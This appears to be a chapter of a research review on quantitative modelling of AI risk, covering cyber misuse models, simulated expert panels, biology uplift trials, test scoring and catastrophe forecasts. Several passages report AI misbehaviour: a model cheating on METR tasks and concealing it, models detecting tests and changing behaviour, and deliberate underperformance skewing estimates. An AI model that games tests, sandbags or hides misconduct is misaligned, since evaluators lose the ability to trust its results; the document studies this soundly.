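In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. They broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and measured harm only in dollars. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose the scenarios. The table shows how the expected loss in each scenario changed when attackers had the best AI models of autumn 2025.

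| Attackers' level | Target | Attack | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Rise, the largest of the nine |
| 2 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Data theft using bought passwords | Rise |
| 2 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Rise |
| 3 | Financial and data-rich organisations | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
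| 3 | Small firms | Ransomware | Rise |
| 3 | Large firms | Ransomware | Fall |
| 4 | Small infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rise |
| 4 | Large infrastructure sites | Sabotage | Rise |
| 5 | Defence, government and communications | Espionage | Fall |

The baselines describe a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. Murray and colleagues took them from news reports, police and government agencies, and security companies, mostly covering the two or three years before AI use spread among criminals. The data are poor because criminals don't publish their failed attempts and victims often hide successful attacks.

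For the AI estimates, they considered 24 benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They also estimated the risk from a future AI model that could reliably solve every task in both, and this risk was generally well above the risk from the 2025 models.

AI's main effect was on the number of attackers in some scenarios, and on the damage or the chance of success in others. The main effect was never on the number of attempts per attacker. Neither more skilled nor less skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI.

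Two pairs of scenarios were meant to test whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of gangs attacking small firms rose while the number attacking large firms hardly changed, so there was no clear sign of such a shift. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more at large sites, but the number of successful attacks rose more at small ones.

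The uncertainty was wide and generally grew with the assumed ability of the AI model. Unlike in the invented example, all four parameters contributed about equally to it, so better data on any one of them would not be enough to resolve it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

### One human panel and eight simulated ones

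Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The process took weeks or months for a single model.

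For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts. They gave each character a professional background and a sequence of reasoning steps to follow. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. But their figures for quantities such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the parameters compounds these differences. If two of the four parameters are each 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it would have been. The human panel estimated a far greater increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

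The human estimates also had a heavier tail. The average simulated loss based on them was higher than three quarters of the individual values, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. The language model gave narrower ranges, and the characters disagreed with each other less than the people did.

This may explain the surprising results for espionage and large-firm ransomware, where giving attackers AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that existing AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But they also often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more even ones, which lowers the average. In the invented example, the average damage per attack is about $285,000 when the range is $50,000 to $800,000. If an expert narrows the range to between $133,000 and $300,000 and leaves the middle at $200,000, the average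 falls to about $206,000. The expected loss drops by more than a quarter, even though the expert's estimate of typical damage has not changed. Murray and colleagues think both the experts' arguments and the narrower ranges contributed, so the lower risk estimates are weak evidence that AI hinders spies or ransomware gangs.

The human panel had its own problems. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate a third as high, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. There is also no record of actual AI-assisted attacks that could show which panel was closer to the truth. But if the human experts were right, the other eight models may considerably understate the effect of AI.

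### Testing simulated experts on known answers

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested simulated panels on questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote the report on the nine cyber models.) They took published scores from the benchmarks Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, hid one score at a time, and had five simulated experts estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the AI systems and tasks.

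When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 filled the role of the experts, the estimates had linear correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. The average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. BountyBench and CyberGym appeared after both models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised those results.

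The panels depended heavily on the information they received. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Lorenz and Fritz count this in the panels' favour, because a useful estimator should get worse when it loses relevant evidence.

The ranges were much less accurate than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This matters for Monte Carlo simulation, which relies on the ranges as much as on the middle values.

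Five characters played by one language model are also a poor substitute for five independent people. On the ransomware questions, different characters on the same language model initially differed by 2.4 points, while the same character on different language models differed by 4.8. After the panels discussed their answers, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. The choice of language model can also change whether the estimates are higher or lower than people's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given lower figures than the human panel for quantities such as the number of gangs, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the people did of how much AI would increase such numbers, at least for the more capable AI models.

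None of this validates an estimate of real-world harm. The panel could predict a hidden benchmark score from how similar systems had performed on the same tasks. Predicting how many gangs will use a new AI system would require knowledge of criminals' incentives, policing and the ransom market, and nobody has 20 comparable cases with known outcomes to give the panel. The number of attacks also has no fixed upper limit, whereas benchmark scores can't exceed 100%. On CyberGym, the panel's largest error came when the hidden system was better than all the systems it had seen. Estimating the harm from future AI models nearly always involves going beyond past examples in this way.

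Lorenz and Fritz claim only that accuracy on known questions is a test any reliable estimator has to pass. Failing it would rule the method out, but passing would not prove the method right. They also compared their panels with human panels, which are an uncertain standard. In an earlier study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals were to succeed in developing malware with the help of AI, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's, so they were necessarily further from the other's.

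### What the modellers doubt

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists weaknesses of these models and was written partly by people who build them, including Malcolm Murray, the first author of both modelling papers. It draws on a workshop with 22 experts.

Most models treat their parameters as independent, but some are probably related. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, and if attacks succeed more often, more gangs will want to try them. Estimating every relationship quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. The nine cyber models account for some of these relationships by tying their estimates to the same benchmark scores, but they do not include the effect of a higher success rate on the number of attackers.

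If the four parameters in the invented example always rose and fell together, the 90% range would be $20 million to $4.5 billion instead of $60 million to $1.5 billion. The average would rise from about $490 million to $1.2 billion, even though the individual estimates stayed the same.

Estimating damage is a separate problem because a few events can account for most of it. Suppose 999 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, eleven times the cost of a typical attack, and an expert who thinks mainly of typical attacks will miss most of the harm. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk in such cases, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying catastrophes. They recommend modelling the extremes separately.

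The simulation also describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how losses vary from year to year. If the experts were sure of both the chance and the cost of a rare disaster, the model would produce a single number for the average loss, which wouldn't show how bad the worst year could be.

The benchmarks are also weak indicators. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase in the nine cyber models came from phishing. That estimate rests mainly on what the simulated experts inferred from performance on hacking tasks. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, all the estimates based on its scores will be too low.

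Using language models as experts adds another difficulty, because they are estimating the dangers of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise the purpose of the questions and give biased answers. They would still like the method to be developed, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack.

Finally, researchers cannot check the most important estimates against outcomes. They can compare flood models with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to estimate have not happened. A few years without one would also be weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is about 99%, and it is still about 90% if the yearly risk is 1 in 100.

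Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models give something like a lower bound, because they cover only part of what could go wrong. It is less clear that the nine cyber models give a lower bound. They also leave out scenarios, but they assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Those assumptions raise the estimates, and nobody knows whether they outweigh the omissions.

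### Are explicit numbers misleading?

With so many doubtful inputs, the results could look more exact than they are, which made participants in the workshop sceptical of very detailed models. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. If experts give each step an 80% chance, the attack has a 10.7% chance of success, but at 70% per step this falls to 2.8%. Few experts could defend choosing 80% over 70%, or the reverse, yet the choice changes the result almost fourfold.

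Murray and colleagues reply that a number can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply the damage from an attack by ten, and consistent yearly figures show no change, the modellers have a reason to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Explicit numbers also let experts see which step they disagree about.

Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts gave surprisingly low estimates for the ransom paid after an attack. The information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000 from those who did. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment itself. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran the panel again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human ones. Describing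 ransoms as "moderate" would probably have hidden the mistake.

This is a good defence of numerical estimates for common attacks. One of the cyber models predicts that each ransomware gang will attack substantially more often once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Even if they do, it will be difficult to tell how much of the increase AI caused, because AI models and criminal methods both keep changing.

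The defence is weaker for rare catastrophes. Critics can still find bad arithmetic or a doubtful assumption, but they can't check the estimate against yearly figures. It may be more honest to use rough categories. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, use likelihood bands that cover whole orders of magnitude, so readers are less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement.

Jackson and colleagues prefer several models built on different assumptions to one very detailed model. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that securing backups would prevent more of it than training staff to recognise phishing. That may be enough to choose between safeguards. It is less useful for deciding whether to release an AI system, because a developer with a fixed risk limit needs to know whether the risk exceeds it.

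## What experiments and capability tests add to an estimate

Scenario models get most of their figures for the effect of AI from experts, human or simulated, who judge what a test score means for an attacker. Experiments can replace some of that judgment with measurement. But getting from a score to an expected harm takes several inferences, and researchers have measurements for only the earlier ones.

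### From a test score to a harm

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the model does well on a set of biology questions. The developer might infer uplift, meaning that people will do better at biology with the model than without it. The developer then has to infer that this uplift would carry over to a real attempt, and estimate how many people the extra successful attempts would kill. That number also depends on how many people try and how well society responds.

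AI models score highly on many capability tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a February post by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models. *ABC-Bench* (2026) uses longer tasks that require both biology and programming, and the leading models match or beat experts on them. But scores depend on how closely a test resembles real work. *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of an older set of biology tests, requires models to write their own answers and often to find the information first. Models were 26% to 46% less accurate on it than on the older version.

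Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, measured how much language models help novices with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use several language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Participants with language models were also more accurate than experts without AI on three of the four collections that had expert scores.

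### The laboratory trial

In a physical laboratory, models of the same generation helped much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

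Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

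Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, including two outside the core. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI lowers the chance of success, which is possible but unlikely under the model.

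In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the outcome. The median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Anyone who used the median forecasts in a scenario model would have assumed that AI more than doubles a novice's chance of finishing.

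The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. The novices had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials, but could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

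### What newer models might change

One explanation for the low uplift is that laboratory work depends on skills people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts and found that bad advice also contributed.

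They looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials, a choice they could make entirely at a computer, before doing any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task, or 21%. But many had asked for several materials, some of them wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, so the manual work may have been a smaller obstacle than it first appeared. (People who chose well may also have been better with their hands, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest.)

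Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. That is a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but it is not a measurement of uplift. There appears to be no published repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the first trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

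Anthropic ran two newer trials that assessed written plans made with the help of Claude Mythos Preview, and described them in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. In one, participants wrote laboratory plans, and those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. In the other trial, which concerned a catastrophic attack, no plan was both greatly improved by AI and likely to succeed. Fewer errors suggest progress, but a plan with four critical errors still fails, and the error count doesn't show how close its author is to a working plan.

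### Multiplying an uncertain effect

Someone estimating the risk of an attack needs the effect of AI on the whole attempt, which usually has many steps. The simplest approach is to apply the estimate for a typical task to each step and multiply. With five steps, the middle estimate and the two ends of the interval give

1.4⁵ ≈ 5.4

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.2

2.62⁵ ≈ 123

AI could therefore make the attempt five times less likely to succeed or more than 120 times more likely.

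In the invented weapons case, 20 people a year try to build a weapon, and each success kills 10,000 people. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without AI, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If AI multiplies that chance by 5.4, it adds 880 deaths a year, which is above the company's limit of 50. At the low end of the multiplier's range, AI prevents about 160 deaths a year, and at the high end it adds more than 23,000.

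This calculation assumes that the same unknown multiplier applies to every step. If each step's multiplier varied independently, the range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 22. The truth is probably between these cases, because a better model would help with most steps, but not equally.

It also assumes that no step is already close to certain. In the trial, 55% of the people without AI grew the cells. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so AI could multiply this one by at most 1.8. Using 1.8 instead of 2.62 for one of the five steps lowers the top of the range from 123 to about 85.

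Multiplying the effects on separate tasks can also count the same benefit twice. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt one of the later tasks, so the success rate for the later task already includes some of the benefit from the earlier one. Hong and colleagues' modelled estimate of the effect on completing the three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas multiplying together an effect of 1.4 for each task gives 2.7. Where a trial has measured a whole sequence, that result is a better guide than the product of the effects on its individual tasks.

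Even an exact laboratory success rate would not determine how many people would die. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated chance of an outbreak. The smaller increase is reasonable, since much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who are already skilled, but it is a judgment and nobody has measured it. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also finds substantial uncertainty about how far such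 capabilities raise real-world risk, because there are practical barriers to making biological weapons.

### How scoring changes a result

The scores at the start of the chain are less reliable than they look. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and the measured time horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts.

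| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours could be too low. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks, which were already scarce, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

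Evaluators must also choose how to score refusals. *ABC-Bench* leaves out questions that a model refuses to answer, while Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero in one of their tests. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 56 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 80% by the first rule and 56% by the second. The higher score is closer to what an attacker could get from a model without safeguards, and the lower one is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Both are legitimate, but a risk model that uses the lower score and then subtracts the effect of safeguards counts them twice.

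### When a test misses what a model can do

A test measures what somebody managed to get out of a model, which may be much less than the model can do. Researchers call this under-elicitation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the language models alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to look at. However, in the one task where Hong and colleagues could check, the people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better.

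*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in stages, can make a system more capable than the model alone. Scaffolding can also give users help that the model alone would have refused.

Refusals can also cause a trial to underestimate uplift. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused. Among novices who finished a hacking challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never finished.

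According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This is harder to correct than a shortage of skilled testers. More test runs reduce random error, but if a model underperforms in every run, its scores will be consistently low, and that consistency will make them look more reliable.

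METR takes cautious reassurance from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour. The model was fairly overt in cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and OpenAI and METR caught it, so they would probably also have caught something worse. But if a future model has a much cleaner record, it could be better behaved or it could have learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think tests before release can distinguish the two, because this would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

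### Hazards that nobody wrote a test for

Developers write tests for hazards they have already listed, so more testing does little to address the unlisted remainder, U. Even known hazards are covered unevenly, because some are much easier to test than others. The laboratory trial studied novices attempting established procedures. METR pointed out in its February post that it would be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts design something new, since experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score novel research. Yet experts may be closer to causing a catastrophe and may need less help from AI to do so.

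An outside review by MCNAIR found a gap in the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic already treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological and chemical weapons, so its assessment concentrates on whether the model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. The newest automated test of those abilities that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups and run larger trials with people.

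Tests sometimes reveal a hazard by accident. METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's skill with software and also learned a good deal about its tendency to break rules, which would not have been visible in a table of scores. Testers can identify some hazards by reading the records of what a model did, including on tasks it passed.

### When a test can rule out a risk

A low score can be more useful than a high one. If an attack requires a certain skill, and a model fails at an easier version of that skill even with expert help and good tools, the model probably can't supply it for the real attack. A high score doesn't show that the model could make the attack possible, because the attack may require other things that the test left out. Companies relied on low scores to argue that their models were safe while those models did worse than experts on biology tests. In its February post, METR concludes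 that such tests are no longer enough by themselves, now that models beat the experts on most of them.

The argument still works for some dangers. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour and 15 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is very short compared with the projects that make up AI research. This, along with the absence of major changes in the model's design and training, supported METR's view that the model was unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying itself and running outside human control.

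METR came to a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol and fully automated AI research, but its own measurement was no longer enough to support it. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders have less evidence they can check.

An uplift trial can rule out an unacceptable risk only if the top of its interval is below the largest effect the risk limit allows. In the invented weapons case with 20 attempts a year, the company could accept a rise in the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.125%, which is a multiplier of about 1.05 per step if spread evenly over five steps. With only one attempt every five years, it could accept a rise to 2.6%, or about 1.9 per step. The interval from the laboratory trial goes up to 2.62, so the company couldn't use it to rule out an unacceptable risk in either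 case. The trial could rule out a threefold effect on a typical task for novices using mid-2025 models.

Those models are already out of date. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's February post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use in between. This works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do for copies that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

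## What expert surveys and forecasting records show

Trials and capability tests measure a few of the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. Researchers can also ask people directly how likely a catastrophe is, whatever its cause. Two large panels answered such questions between autumn 2025 and summer 2026, and the highest figure from one was about 70 times the main figure from the other.

### The Delphi study

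*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw everyone's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

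For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something comparable but harder to measure, such as a total surveillance state. The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they take cost-effective measures, which the experts had to imagine for themselves.

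| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24. The intervals show how much the averages might change with another sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

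### Two lower sets of figures

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a round from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

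In September the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to language models, as it explains in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median answer of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The medians were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. Answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The institute updates the figures, and in October *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported that the one for 2050 was below 5%.

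### How much the definitions explain

LEAP's threshold is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi study's monetary threshold is in effect lower than its threshold for deaths. The study equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while AIRO, for its smaller categories of harm, equates $220 billion with 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. At AIRO's rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths.

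The losses also don't have to occur all at once. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Five years of losses at these levels would total well over $100 billion. A Delphi expert who attributed most of those losses to AI could predict a catastrophe without expecting any single disaster. The Delphi survey also left the baseline unclear, since one participant asked whether harm meant all harm involving AI or only the marginal harm.

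Another LEAP question, which makes the panels easier to compare, was about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it did happen, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031. The same panel gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill 10% of humanity by 2030, so raising the threshold to that level lowers its estimate about fiftyfold.

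The 16% also lies between the Delphi study's highest figures, 12% with mitigations and 21.5% without. But the panels were estimating different things, so this doesn't show that they agree. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths instead of a million, and its 16% covers every kind of harm from AI, whereas each Delphi figure covers one of 24 risks. However, the Delphi experts could count a collapse of democracy that caused few deaths and little financial loss. These differences in definition probably account for most of the seventyfold gap, but the Delphi experts still seem more worried.

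### Who answered, and how

One possible reason is how participants were recruited. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others nominated themselves or came through professional networks. Participants needed experience of AI governance or risk work, and each rated the risks in their own speciality. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than AI experts in general.

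LEAP draws on a somewhat different group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts in an earlier round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. They also expect powerful AI fairly late, with a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. This helps explain a low figure for 2030.

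The form of the question may also have affected the answers. Experts had to divide 100 points among five severity levels, which makes an answer as small as 0.3% awkward to give. An expert with no idea how bad things will get might spread the points evenly, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The Delphi experts weren't simply doing this, because their average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49, and an even spread would give 3.0.

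Also, the Delphi figures are means, while the LEAP figures are medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a few high answers may have raised the means considerably.

The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributed. Asking each panel the other's questions would be a simple way to find out, but it would probably not remove all the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when such AI will arrive and concluded that substantial disagreement remains even when people use the same definitions and information.

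### Do the 24 probabilities fit together?

Taken together, the Delphi figures might seem to imply that a catastrophe is almost certain. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

Since 5% is the minimum, the true product would be higher. Under business as usual, with 18 risks at 10% and six at 5%, it is

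1 − (0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 89%

The opposite assumption is that the risks are fully dependent, so that the less likely catastrophes happen only when the most likely one does. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then the largest single estimate, which is 12% with mitigations and 21.5% without. The same 24 answers are therefore consistent with a catastrophe being anywhere from unlikely to probable. They also imply that the 24 catastrophes cannot all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities would then add up to more than 100% (24 × 5% = 120%).

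Much of the overlap comes from how the categories are defined. If competing companies released an unsafe model and terrorists used it to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and governance failure. This overlap brings the total closer to the low end. But environmental damage from data centres has little in common with an engineered pandemic, so the largest single figure is probably too low for the total.

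LEAP's 16% is for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which is lower than the Delphi study's thresholds for deaths and money. The 16% is therefore inconsistent with a 71% chance of passing the higher thresholds by 2030, unless most of the 71% comes from other harms, such as lost privacy.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that they warned against combining the figures. Different experts rated different risks, so the averages may not be consistent with each other, as one person's estimates should be. Asking the whole panel for that chance directly would have been more informative than any calculation from the 24 answers.

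### The 2022 tournament and its results

These are opinions, and the best available test of such opinions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The table compares the institute's published 2022 forecasts with the newer ones. All use the death of about 10% of humanity as the threshold.

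| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts of 2022 and 2026 were different panels, so the lower figures for 2050 and 2100 don't show that anyone became less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

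Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
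| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

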